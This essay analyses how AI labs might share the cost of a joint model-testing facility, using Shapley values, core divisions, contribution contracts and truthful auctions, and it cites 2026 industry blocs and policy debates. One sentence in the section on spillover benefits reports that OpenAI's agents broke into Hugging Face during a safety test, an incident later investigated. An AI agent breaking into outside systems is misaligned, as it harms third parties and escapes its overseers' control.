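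To share value, the facility would need to know what a certificate is worth to each lab under every possible set of members, including sets that have never occurred. The leader would have a reason to exaggerate how much it loses when the follower joins. A payment from the follower to the leader might also draw attention from competition authorities. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit run their pooled fund, partly because competitors who pool resources can raise antitrust concerns. Their fund would pay only for assessments, and a fee that compensates a market leader for a rival's entry would be much harder to defend.

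### Benefits that a lab gets without paying

Outside testing can help labs that do not pay for it. It may make the members' models safer, which lowers the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. It may also produce public findings, such as a new test or a report on how a safeguard failed.

The first kind of benefit need not affect the guarantee. If testing one lab's models reduces every other lab's risk by a fixed amount, the other labs benefit whether or not they join, so the benefit belongs in the term that depends only on what others do. The labs still reach an equilibrium, but too few may join because no lab counts the benefit to its rivals.

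The second kind is harder to handle because one facility may be enough to produce the findings for everyone. Suppose the facility costs 12, its members split the cost equally, and each of three labs gains 7 from the findings regardless of who pays.

| Number of other labs paying | Gain if the lab pays too | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 − 12 = −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 |

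Each lab does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so none of them pays. The findings would be worth 21 to the labs in total and cost 12, so the labs forgo a gain of 9.

This game passes the four-cycle test because each lab's membership affects another's gain from joining equally in both directions. The effect is −1 if the third lab is out and +2 if it is in. The potential is 0 for an empty facility and −5, −11 and −15 for one, two and three members. It is highest when the facility is empty, so the equilibrium that the Shapley value guarantees is one in which no lab joins.

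Dividing the cost differently would not help. Under any budget-balanced rule without negative charges, at least one member pays something. If there are other members, it can leave, save its fee and still get the benefit of 7. A sole member also gains by leaving, because it pays 12 for a benefit worth 7.

A lab that benefits much more than the others might pay the whole cost. If A gained 13 instead of 7, it would pay the full 12 for a net gain of 1, while B and C would each gain 7 without paying.

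### Contracts that need a minimum number of signatures

In this example, labs stop paying because the facility continues without them. A clause that voids the contract unless enough labs sign can change that. If the contract is void, nobody pays and the facility does not open.

| Signatures required | Who pays | Gain of each payer | Gain of a lab that does not pay | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
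| No minimum | Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Exactly two labs | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Three | All three labs | 3 | – | 9 |

With a minimum of two signatories, neither lab that has signed wants to withdraw, because it would cancel the contract and lose its gain of 1. The third lab doesn't want to sign, because its gain would fall from 7 to 3.

The labs still have to settle which two will pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied games of this kind in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), where each person can make a fixed contribution and the good requires a certain number of contributions. They found that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to contribute, but the theory does not determine which people. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* gives the example of a manager who needs exactly two employees to serve as union representatives. All the staff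 want representatives, but each has to guess whether enough others will volunteer.

If the labs cannot coordinate, they may do badly. In the equilibrium where all three randomise in the same way, each signs with probability 1/3. At least two then sign only about 26% of the time, and each lab's average gain is 0.78, compared with 3 if they coordinate.

If the labs decide one after another, the first has an advantage because it can refuse, knowing that the other two will then have to sign or go without the facility. A lab therefore has a reason to announce early and publicly that it will not take part.

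Requiring at least three signatures before the agreement takes effect removes the dispute over who pays. It also removes the risk in signing, because a lab owes nothing unless the others sign too. It is still an equilibrium for no lab to sign, since one signature alone changes nothing, but no lab gains by holding back. The same clause would fill the three-tier facility that no lab wanted to join first.

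The clause's weakness is that the labs must believe it. Suppose C refuses to sign the three-lab contract. A and B would each gain 1 by signing a new contract between themselves, and C would then gain 7 without paying. If C expects them to do this, it will refuse. The clause works only if A and B cannot rewrite it, or if C believes they won't. It becomes less credible once the facility has bought its equipment, because the remaining members would then lose more by closing it. Requiring unanimity also gives every lab a veto, including one that expects to gain nothing.

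The contract can work even if labs outside it benefit without paying. Meta and many developers of open models, which the planned Standards Authority will probably not assess at first, might still use its published standards and findings. If its three founders each gained 7 and their contract required all three to take part, each would pay 4 and keep 3, however many other companies benefited. *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2011) studies the general case, in which a paying group forms voluntarily and others benefit without joining it.

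### Letting the labs name their own contributions

A contract with fixed shares fails if one lab's share is more than the findings are worth to it. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analyse a more flexible arrangement in which everyone offers any amount they like. If the offers cover the cost, they fund the good. Otherwise, the collector returns the money.

If the facility costs 12 and three labs would each gain 7, any set of offers that totals exactly 12 is an equilibrium, as long as no offer exceeds 7. Offers of 4, 4 and 4 qualify, as do offers of 7, 5 and 0. A lab that cut its offer would lose the facility, and a lab that raised it would pay more for the same findings.

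The facility can also fail in equilibrium. If each lab offers 2, the total is 6. To close the gap alone, a lab would have to raise its offer to 8, more than the findings are worth to it.

Bagnoli and Lipman argue that labs would not get stuck there. In the two-lab case, A and B again gain 7 each from a facility that costs 12. Offering 7 or more is pointless, because a lab would at best break even. If A expects B to offer less than 7, an offer of 5 or less from A cannot fund the facility, so A loses nothing by offering more than 5. The same is true of B. Once both offer more than 5, either lab can cover any shortfall by raising its own offer to a total below 7, and still gain.

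The paper's general proof uses a stricter definition of equilibrium. It first removes any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then requires the remaining choices to make sense even if there is a small chance that other players make mistakes. The equilibria that survive are exactly the core, which for the three labs is every division of the 12 in which each lab pays between 0 and 7. The arrangement therefore gets the facility funded, but unlike the three-signature contract, it allows one lab to pay nothing.

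If the labs' offers exceed the cost, the facility can still balance its budget by returning the excess, as long as offering another dollar never raises a lab's refund by more than a dollar.

The arrangement can fail when the facility can be built in more than one size. Bagnoli and Lipman illustrate this with streetlights, and their figures, multiplied by ten, could describe two rounds of tests. The first round costs 10 and the second 13. Each of two labs values the first at 10 and the second at 7, so both rounds are worth funding. Together they cost 23, so at least one lab must offer 11.5 or more. If that lab cuts its offer by 10, the two offers still total 13, which is enough for the first round. The lab saves 10 and loses only the second round, which it values at 7.

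The solution is to collect the money in stages, with new offers for each round of tests and a refund whenever a stage falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman show that this yields the efficient amount under a still stricter definition of equilibrium. A facility with several tiers could likewise seek commitments one tier at a time, so that a lab that cuts its offer puts a whole tier at risk.

These results assume that every lab knows what the findings are worth to the others. A little uncertainty makes little difference in the single-stage version. With more uncertainty, labs may offer too little, because each weighs the money it could save against the chance that the total falls short.

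### When repeated dealings could replace the contract

Labs that renew their membership every year could also enforce payment without a minimum-signature clause. Suppose each of the three labs pays 4 a year as long as everyone has paid, and all stop permanently if any lab leaves. A lab then gains 3 a year by staying, or 7 in the first year and nothing afterwards by leaving.

If a lab values a dollar next year at *d* dollars now, staying is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which is at least 7 when *d* is at least 4/7. Labs would therefore keep paying if a dollar next year is worth at least about 57 cents to them now, after allowing for the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason. If the others took two years to notice or respond to a departure, this minimum would rise to about 76 cents.

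A membership list makes departures easy to see. Labs must expect to need one another for years, which is a harder condition to meet. A lab that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals, or to run out of money, has less to lose when cooperation ends. As with the contract, the remaining labs must also be willing to stop paying when one leaves.

### Which benefits labs can keep to themselves

The facility needs none of these arrangements if enough of the benefit is private, meaning that it goes only to members. Suppose part of each lab's benefit of 7 is private. When all three labs are members, a lab that leaves saves 4 and loses only the private part, so it stays if that part is worth at least 4. In general, shared benefits do not affect a lab's decision unless its departure would close or shrink the facility.

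Market access is the clearest private benefit, because a lab cannot meet a legal requirement with its rival's test results. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act specifies when developers need an independent assessment, which a lab's own staff cannot provide. But the lab can usually hire an outside assessor separately, which limits what it would pay for the facility.

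Insurance could provide another private benefit. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers might charge less to companies that undergo credible outside evaluations. They see two obstacles. The most serious AI risks are global, so insurers can't treat them like local accidents such as car crashes, and developers have little reason to insure against harm until their liability for it is clear. Their 2025 proposal gives no examples of insurers who already offer such discounts.

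Evidence of customer demand is more direct but still incomplete. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that many companies, including the defense and technology contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the prompt. A shared facility could supply that information, but clients who hire their own evaluators can get it without any payment from the lab. Their spending shows that buyers want to know more about models, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a higher price for certified models would be.

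Marketing is also a private benefit, but it involves rivalry. Curi notes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to advertise new models, including their scores on coding and mathematics. Such scores help a lab mainly by placing it above its competitors, like the leader in the earlier example. A certificate could also be valuable because some rivals can't get one. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

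Spillover benefits are easiest to see after an accident. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. METR investigated, and any lab that tests agents could learn from what went wrong without paying METR. In September 2026, OpenAI also published a method for reporting incidents, after identifying six new ones. Rivals can copy the method for free. OpenAI's decision to publish it anyway resembles the case of the lab that gained 13, since one company may produce a shared benefit alone if its own cost is low enough.

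Other labs benefit from safer models only if the tested lab acts on the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as common measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without such a duty, a lab could benefit privately from a certificate while the rest of the industry gained little from its testing.

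Some labs have backed rules that would also apply to their rivals. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work. A lab that worries about paying while others free-ride would have reason to support such a law, but so would a large lab that could bear the cost more easily than its smaller competitors. The bill would not necessarily require labs to share an evaluation facility.

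## Groups of labs that leave together

In a Nash equilibrium, no lab can gain by acting alone, but several labs might agree to leave together and open their own facility.

Whether a group of labs can gain by leaving together depends first on how the facility's members divide the bill. If the division is outside the core, at least one group of labs pays more in total than its own facility would cost, so those labs could leave and share the saving.

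Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium applies the same idea to the labs' choices. In a strong equilibrium, no group of labs, of any size, can change its choices together so that every member gains while the other labs' choices stay the same. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) point out in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* that most games have no strong equilibrium. One example is the game between the three labs that could all use the same published findings. Each lab did better by not paying, so no lab paid in the only Nash equilibrium, but each would gain 3 if all three paid.

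### Why submodular costs protect against group departures

Under the Shapley value, Lab A pays $4 million a year for the three-tier facility, Lab B pays $8 million and Lab C pays $18 million. No group of labs could pay less with its own facility.

| Group | Pays at the shared facility | Cost of its own facility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 30 |
| A and B | 12 | 20 |
| A and C | 22 | 30 |
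| B and C | 26 | 30 |

Shapley proved in 1971 that his value is in the core whenever the cost is submodular. Suppose labs join in some order and each is charged the cost it adds. Under submodular costs, outsiders who join before a group's members can only reduce what those members add. The group therefore pays no more than if its members had joined an empty facility, which is the cost of a facility of their own. For example, A and B together pay exactly 20 in the order A, B, C, and nothing if C joins first. Because the limit holds for every order, it also holds for the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders and charges A and B a total of 12.

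The argument works for any average of the orders, so weighted Shapley values are in the core too. Other rules can also produce divisions in the core. Here the core contains every division in which no lab pays a negative amount, A pays at most 12, and C pays at least 10, the price of the tier that only C uses. An equal split of 10 each is in the core.

Labs may still leave under a core division if they can test cheaply in-house, because the core as defined here compares a group's bill only with the cost of a new facility. To cover every alternative, the definition has to set a group's cost at the lowest cost of testing its members' models, whether together or separately.

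Labs that act as a group can also help a facility. In the example where testing is worth 5, 9 and 20 to the three labs, the empty facility is a Nash equilibrium because no lab would join first, but it is not a strong equilibrium because all three would gain by joining together. Full membership is a strong equilibrium, because any group that left would face shares at least as high in a smaller facility.

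### When rivals' models must be kept apart

Secrecy costs can remove this protection. Suppose a facility costs 12, plus 2 for each member's tests and 2 for each pair of members, to keep their models apart. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that the Shapley value is an equal split when the cost depends only on the number of members, as it does here.

| Members | Fixed cost | Tests | Separation | Total | Each pays | Cost added by the last member |
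|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 42 | 8.4 | 10 |

Suppose five labs must all have their models tested, and testing in-house would cost each lab at least 14. If all five share a facility, each pays 8.4, so no lab gains by leaving alone. But three labs can leave together and pay 8 each.

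Their departure does not settle the matter if every facility accepts newcomers.

| Arrangement | What the labs pay | What happens next | Potential of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 8.4 each | Three leave together, to pay 8 | 47.4 |
| Three and two | 8 and 9 | One of the two joins the three, to pay 8 | 54 |
| Four and one | 8 and 14 | The last lab joins the four, to pay 8.4 | 53 |

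The five labs are then all together again. Sharing one facility is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is not strong, so this game has no strong equilibrium. The Shapley value's potential does not prevent the cycle because it applies to moves by one lab at a time. Each single move in the table lowers the potential of the cost, but the joint departure raises it. The first lab to leave would pay 14 until the others arrived, so it agrees to go only because they come too.

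If the three labs could refuse newcomers, the cycle would stop there. They would have no financial reason to admit a fourth lab, because they would each pay 8 with or without it. The two facilities would cost 24 and 18, the same total of 42 as before, but the split would shift 1.2 of the bill from the three labs to the other two. Four labs could also leave and shut out the fifth, which would raise the total to 46.

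The savings are small in this example. Each lab in a group of three would save 0.4 by leaving, so the group would stay if hiring new staff and reconnecting its systems cost each lab more than that per year. An exit fee could have the same effect.

Separation costs also limit how many similar labs one facility can hold. When the *s*-th lab joins, each existing member's share of the fixed cost falls by the fixed cost divided by *s*(*s* − 1), and its share of the separation cost rises by half the cost per pair. The facility can therefore hold *s* labs together as long as

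*s*(*s* − 1) ≤ 2 × fixed cost / separation cost per pair

With a fixed cost of 12 and a separation cost of 2, the limit is four labs. Halving the separation cost raises the limit only to five.

Secrecy costs don't always give a group of labs a reason to leave. In the first example, they kept the cost from being submodular, but the Shapley charges of 10, 10 and 7 were still in the core, because each pair together paid at most 20 and would have paid 23 for its own facility.

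### When no division of the bill works

In the five-lab example, replacing the Shapley value with another formula would not remove the incentive to leave, because the core is empty, meaning that under any split of the full cost, some group of labs would pay less by leaving together. Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the exact condition for a non-empty core in the 1960s.

The core contains at least one division of the cost if and only if splitting the labs' time among several groups would never cost less than running a single facility for everybody. Each group would run its own facility for part of the year, with all its members taking part for that time, and pay that fraction of the facility's annual cost. Each lab's time across its groups must add up to one year.

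A division of the cost is in the core if no group of labs would pay less by leaving. When the facility costs 42 a year for five labs and 32 for any four, the core is empty. In a core division, each of the five possible groups of four would pay at most 32, so their payments would add up to at most 160. That sum counts each lab four times, so the five labs together would pay at most 40, which is 2 short of the bill. If a donor gave the facility 2 a year, each lab could pay 8, and no group could do better by leaving.

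The timetable only tests whether the groups' alternatives are too good for any one cost split to match them all, so it need not be practical. *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (Hoefer, 2010) describes a version for problems in which players must buy resources that together serve everyone. In these problems, the core is non-empty exactly when buying fractions of resources would be no cheaper than buying whole ones.

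The Shapley value may be outside the core even when the core is not empty. Suppose each of three labs would spend 12 to test alone, but A owns a secure cluster with room for one other lab, and sharing it saves 6. A and B together then cost 18, as do A and C. B and C cost 24, and all three cost 30. The Shapley value charges A 8 and the others 11 each, so A and B pay 19 together, but they would pay only 18 if they left C out. The only division in the core charges A 6 and the others 12 each. A keeps the whole saving because B and C compete for one place. A generalized weighted Shapley value with A in the top priority class gives these charges, as the theorem that links core divisions to weights implies.

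### Which games have a strong equilibrium

Epstein and colleagues looked for network layouts that have a strong equilibrium whatever the links cost. They mainly studied the case where the users of each link split its cost equally.

If all players need the same connection, a strong equilibrium always exists, and in it everyone shares the cheapest route. A group that moved elsewhere would pay for new links that cost at least as much as the old ones, and would split that cost among no more players than before. Likewise, if labs all need the same tests and providers have only fixed costs, no group gains by leaving the cheapest provider, however many labs use it. The five-lab facility is therefore vulnerable because of separation costs.

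Epstein and colleagues prove that a strong equilibrium always exists on series-parallel networks when the players start from one point but have different destinations. A series-parallel network is built from single links by joining pieces end to end or side by side. Labs that buy testing in tiers fit this pattern, because each starts with tier 1, picks among competing providers at every tier, and stops at the last tier it needs. If the players also have different starting points, the guarantee covers only extension-parallel networks, in which any end-to-end join must add just a single link. For each case, the paper gives an example outside the permitted class that has no strong equilibrium.

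A strong equilibrium can cost more than the minimum. *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?* (2014) reports that Epstein and colleagues and, independently, Albers proved that it costs at most *H*(*n*) times the minimum under equal sharing. The facility that lost its five members one at a time ends up close to this bound, with a total cost of 2.25 times the minimum. Its empty outcome is a strong equilibrium because any group that tried to reopen it would include at least one lab that paid more than its in-house cost.

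Labs can avoid that result if they name their own contributions. Hoefer proved that every strong equilibrium then has the lowest possible total cost. If the total were higher, all the players could switch to the cheapest arrangement and cut everyone's payment by the same percentage. He also proved that a strong equilibrium requires a non-empty core, and that for facility location and some related problems a non-empty core is enough. The five labs have a non-empty core because they could divide the 61 in proportion to their in-house costs. In some network problems, however, the core is non-empty but no strong equilibrium exists.

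### The blocs of 2026

AI companies had formed at least two blocs by September 2026. There was no shared testing facility for them to leave, but the reporting on these blocs gives some idea of why a company might refuse to share one.

The bloc closest to a testing facility consists of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders of the planned Standards Authority. The reported reason for this grouping is political, although three is also one of the cheapest group sizes in the separation example. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. They had previously founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft. The founders do not expect to include Meta at first, but the Authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment, so Meta could become subject to its standards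 later.

Meta's reported objections concern an earlier plan for a national regulator. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised President Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach. Zuckerberg also argued publicly in August that delaying model releases by even a month would endanger the American lead over China (张, *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*). 李 attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

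David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, favoured voluntary labels modelled on film ratings. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that industry would have run the body under either plan. The main choice was therefore whether a common body could delay a release. It is still unclear whether the Standards Authority can do so, because its founders had not set out its enforcement powers by late September, as Stan notes.

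Nvidia started the other bloc, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July. The Alliance develops open tools for protecting AI systems, and it grew from about two dozen organizations to more than 120 in its first eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon contributed software. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by early August. In September, Nvidia moved the Alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expects the move to ease companies' concerns that Nvidia controls the group.

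The Alliance has the clearest cost motive, because its members share tools that each would otherwise have to write. Open code costs little to copy and does not require anyone to keep rivals' models apart, which may help explain how the group grew so fast. Its proposed confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents would be harder to share, because it would hold members' secrets and so might have separation costs of its own. The channel also overlaps with the Authority's plan to set rules for reporting incidents, so the two blocs could end up with competing standards.

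None of this reporting describes a company that stayed out because its share of a bill was too high. A release delay harms the lab, but that harm is not part of the facility's bill, so no cost-sharing rule can shift it to other members. If a lab expects the delay to hurt it more than testing helps it, it will stay out even when membership is free. A lower fee would also not resolve a dispute over appointments or the definition of a frontier model.

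Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord with the White House and later agreed to hire their own outside auditors. This suggests that they object more to a common body with power over releases than to outside checks, although signing a nonbinding accord is weak evidence of what they would accept.

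## Labs that hide what testing is worth to them

Normally, only a lab itself knows its limit, the most it will pay to join. In a cost-sharing game that need not matter, because the facility publishes its rule and each lab decides for itself whether to join. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues distinguish such a game from a cost-sharing mechanism, in which the facility also asks the labs for their private valuations. The facility then uses the answers to choose its members and their charges.

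By asking labs what testing is worth to them before it buys equipment or hires staff, the facility can learn which labs would leave at which price. But a lab that expects its answer to affect its bill has a reason to lie.

### An auction with rising prices

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, analysed a procedure that removes this reason when costs are submodular. With Shapley shares, it works as follows:

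1. Each lab submits a sealed bid, which should equal its limit.
2. The facility calculates every lab's Shapley share as if all of them were members.
3. It drops each lab whose bid is below its share.
4. It recalculates the shares for the remaining labs and repeats step 3 until every remaining bid covers the lab's share. Those labs join and pay their shares, and the others pay nothing.

Suppose the labs at the three-tier facility value testing at 5, 9 and 20 (in millions of dollars a year, as before) and have no cheaper alternative. The facility quotes 4, 8 and 18, each lab bids at least its quoted price, and the auction ends in the first round. When the same labs decided separately, the facility could stay empty because none would join first. The auction avoids this problem because it starts with all three labs as members.

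Under submodular costs the Shapley rule is cross-monotonic, so a lab's quote can only rise as others drop out. If a lab bids less than its limit, either nothing changes for it or the facility drops it at a price it would have accepted. Bidding more than its limit matters only once the quote has passed that limit. The quote cannot fall again, so the lab would pay more than testing is worth to it. Bidding the true limit is therefore always at least as good as any other bid, a property called strategyproofness.

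Groups of labs cannot gain by coordinating false bids either. If the false bids bring in no lab that honest bidding would have left out, the membership is the same or smaller, and no charge falls. If they do bring in such labs, the honest auction would have dropped one of them first. That lab would have faced a quote above its limit while all the labs in the new membership were still present, so its charge is now at least that high. If it took part in the scheme, it loses money. If it did not, it bid honestly, and the facility would have dropped it because its bid is below its charge. Moulin and Shenker call this property group strategyproofness, meaning that no group can misstate its bids so that some members gain and none loses.

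The procedure works with any cross-monotonic rule, including the egalitarian rule and, for submodular costs, weighted Shapley values. But the facility must set the weights before it sees the bids. If it charged the five labs in the earlier example in proportion to the in-house costs they reported, Lab A could cut its charge from 26.7 to 17.1 by reporting 30 instead of 60. Labs might also bid low this year if they expected the facility to use their bids to set next year's weights.

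### A facility that closes although it is worth its cost

Now suppose Lab C values testing at 17 instead of 20.

| Labs remaining | Quotes | Bids | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 8, 18 | 5, 9, 17 | C |
| A, B | 6, 14 | 5, 9 | A and B |
| None | – | – | – |

The facility closes, although testing is worth 31 to the labs in total and would cost 30. The auction has no way to charge A or B for the missing 1 on C's bill, even though both bid more than they were asked to pay.

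The labs could solve this privately. If A and B each paid C 0.6 to bid 18, C would gain 0.2 and A and B would gain 0.4 each. Group strategyproofness does not rule out such deals, because it assumes that labs don't pay one another. This deal would do no harm, but A and B would have to know roughly how far short C's bid was, and each would prefer the other to pay.

No change to the auction can remove the problem completely. Jerry Green, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1976 that no mechanism can always be truthful, budget-balanced and efficient, meaning that it chooses the members with the largest total gain. The result is often credited only to Green and Laffont, who covered it in a 1979 book. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) found that the conflict gets no worse when participants start out unaware of some options and have to pool what they know.

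In the example, B and C bid 26 together, so full membership is worthwhile if A values testing at 4 or more. An efficient mechanism must therefore include A whenever it bids at least 4. A's charge can't depend on its exact bid, or A would choose the bid with the lowest charge. If the charge were 4.5, a lab that valued testing at 4.2 would understate its value to stay out. If it were 3, a lab that valued testing at 3.5 would overstate its value to get in. Only a charge of exactly 4 never gives A a reason to misstate its value. By the same reasoning, B must pay 8 and C must pay 16, so the three charges fall 2 short of the facility's cost.

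These charges extend the auction that William Vickrey proposed for a single item, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Moulin and Shenker proved that this is the only efficient and truthful mechanism for submodular costs that never pays labs to join and never charges them more than they bid. It leaves the three-tier facility at most 20 short, which happens when the labs bid high enough that they pay the same as under the marginal-contribution rule.

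A donor willing to cover the deficit would also have to worry about collusion. If A raised its bid from 5 to 12, it would still pay 4, but B's charge would fall from 8 to 1 and C's from 16 to 10. If all three bid 30, the donor would pay the full 20 a year for a facility that yields a total gain of 1. Moulin and Shenker therefore prefer mechanisms that cover the cost, even though these sometimes turn away labs that should be members.

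### How much the auction can lose

Moulin and Shenker proved that the auction's worst possible loss always equals the potential of the cost minus the cost itself, here 44 − 30 = 14. The loss gets close to 14 if the limits of labs A, B and C are just below 12, 14 and 18. C refuses to pay 18, B then refuses to pay 14, and A refuses to pay 12 alone. The limits total almost 44 and the cost is 30, so the labs miss a gain of almost 14.

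They also proved that every other cross-monotonic rule that covers the cost has a larger worst loss, which is a reason to choose the Shapley value that does not depend on fairness. Under any such rule, the labs' entry payments add up to the potential when averaged over all orders of joining. Under the Shapley value they total 44 in every order. Under the egalitarian rule the total ranges from 32 to 55, and labs with limits just under their payments in the most expensive order would lose almost 25.

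Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, express the bound as a multiple of the cost. If the best membership has *k* labs, the auction loses at most

[ *H*(*k*) − 1 ] × the cost of serving them

where *H*(*k*) is the harmonic number from the price of stability. The multiple is about 0.83 for three labs, 1.28 for five and 1.93 for ten. The three-tier facility does better than the general bound of 25 because only tier 1 has three users. The facility that lost its five members one at a time comes close to its own bound: an auction with equal shares would drop the same labs in the same order and lose 76, compared with a maximum of 78.3.

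The limit on the loss is stated as a multiple of the cost because no share of the possible gain can be guaranteed in every case. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cite a proof that any truthful mechanism that covers its cost will sometimes serve nobody when a positive gain was available. The risk is greatest when the labs' combined limits barely exceed the cost. If the possible gain is at least twice the cost, the auction secures at least 58% of that gain for three labs and 36% for five.

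Better auctions can't improve the worst case much. In *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, Dobzinski and Ovadia report that for every truthful mechanism that always covers the cost, the bill plus the value lost by excluded labs can exceed its minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of labs. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) shows that if access must go to every lab or none, the worst-case factor is at least *n* − 1 + 1/*n*, or 4.2 for five labs, compared with about 2.3 for the Shapley auction. Certificates, which can be withheld from individual labs, are therefore much easier to fund this way than published findings.

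A subsidy can reduce the loss. If a donor paid 6% of every bill in the example, C's quote would fall to 16.9, all three labs would join, and the donor would pay 1.8 a year. But Roughgarden and Sundararajan point out that charges below cost create a different kind of waste, because a lab may join even when testing is worth less to it than the amount it adds to the bill.

### When secrecy or rivalry makes lying pay

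Honest bidding is safe only if the quotes to the remaining labs never fall when a lab drops out. Secrecy costs can break that condition. At the earlier facility that had to keep each pair of members apart, each lab paid 8.4 when there were five members but 8 when there were three or four. Suppose A and B have limits of 8.2 and the other three labs have higher limits. If all five bid honestly, the facility drops both A and B in the first round. If A bids 9 instead, the facility drops only B, and A joins for 8. But if B also bids 9, both pay 8.4, which is more than their limits.

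Dobzinski and Ovadia propose a mechanism that is truthful for every cost function. It chooses the group of members whose total bids exceed the potential of the cost by the most, and charges each member the lowest bid that would still have got it chosen. The charges always cover the cost but may exceed it, and groups of labs can manipulate the outcome. The mechanism can also be more restrictive than the Moulin–Shenker auction. With bids of 5, 9 and 20, it would keep the three-tier facility closed, because the bids total 34 and the potential is 44.

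Rivalry causes a different problem, because the proof assumes that a lab cares only about its own testing and bill. With those same bids, C gains 2 by joining. If A's and B's certificates would cost C more than 2 in lost sales, C does better by bidding below 18. The facility then drops C, and A and B refuse their higher quotes, so neither rival gets a certificate. An outsider would see the same thing if C had found its share too high.

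### Experiments with students

In *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, Gailmard and Palfrey (2005) compared this kind of auction with voluntary offers, using students from two colleges in Pasadena, California. All 66 students made voluntary offers, and 30 of them also took part in the auction. The experimenters formed new groups of three in each round. Each student rolled a die to determine whether a shared good was worth 29, 45 or 90 to them, and knew only their own value. The good cost each group 102, regardless of who used it.

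Under serial cost sharing, which for a single fixed cost is the Shapley auction, a student could agree to pay nothing, up to a third of the cost or up to half. About 85% of choices were truthful, and mistakes were rarer when they lost the student more. Under the main alternative, students could offer any amount. If the offers totalled at least 102, everyone could use the good, and the students split the cost in proportion to their offers. Students can benefit from lying under this rule, but it produced more of the available gain than serial cost sharing did.

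| Values in the group | Gain available | Captured by serial cost sharing | Captured by proportional offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 33 | 100% | 69% |
| 29, 90, 90 | 107 | 73% | 92% |
| 29, 45, 90 | 62 | 19% | 60% |
| All groups | – | 68% | 84% |

The third row resembles the case where C refuses to pay 18. The student who values the project at 29 should refuse to pay 34, the one at 45 should then refuse 51, and the one at 90 should refuse 102. Serial cost sharing captured anything there only because some students bid too high. Offers with no refund of the excess captured 69% overall.

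Gailmard and Palfrey expect serial cost sharing to do better than voluntary offers in large enough groups, where members are more tempted to offer too little. A testing facility with three to six members is closer in size to the groups in their experiment. If its members value testing very differently, voluntary offers may work better than a truthful auction.

Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, studied a different decision, which was how much of a shared resource to use. Her 484 subjects played in pairs, each choosing a quantity from 1 to 12, and the joint cost was the square of the total. One rule for dividing the cost charged both players the same price per unit. The other was the serial formula from Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992). Under this formula, the smaller user pays half of what the joint cost would be if both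 used the smaller amount, and the larger user pays the rest.

When subjects could see the full table of payoffs, they played the equilibrium at similar rates under the two rules. In the eighth and last round, 89% chose the equilibrium quantity under the serial rule and 81% under the uniform price, a difference that was not statistically significant. In other sessions, subjects saw only their own choices and payoffs, and had a new partner in each of 150 rounds. They played the equilibrium about 56% of the time under the serial rule and earned about 80% of the possible total, compared with about 16% and 63% under the uniform price. Razzolini, Reksulak and Dorsey, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule*, also found nearly efficient results after some learning.

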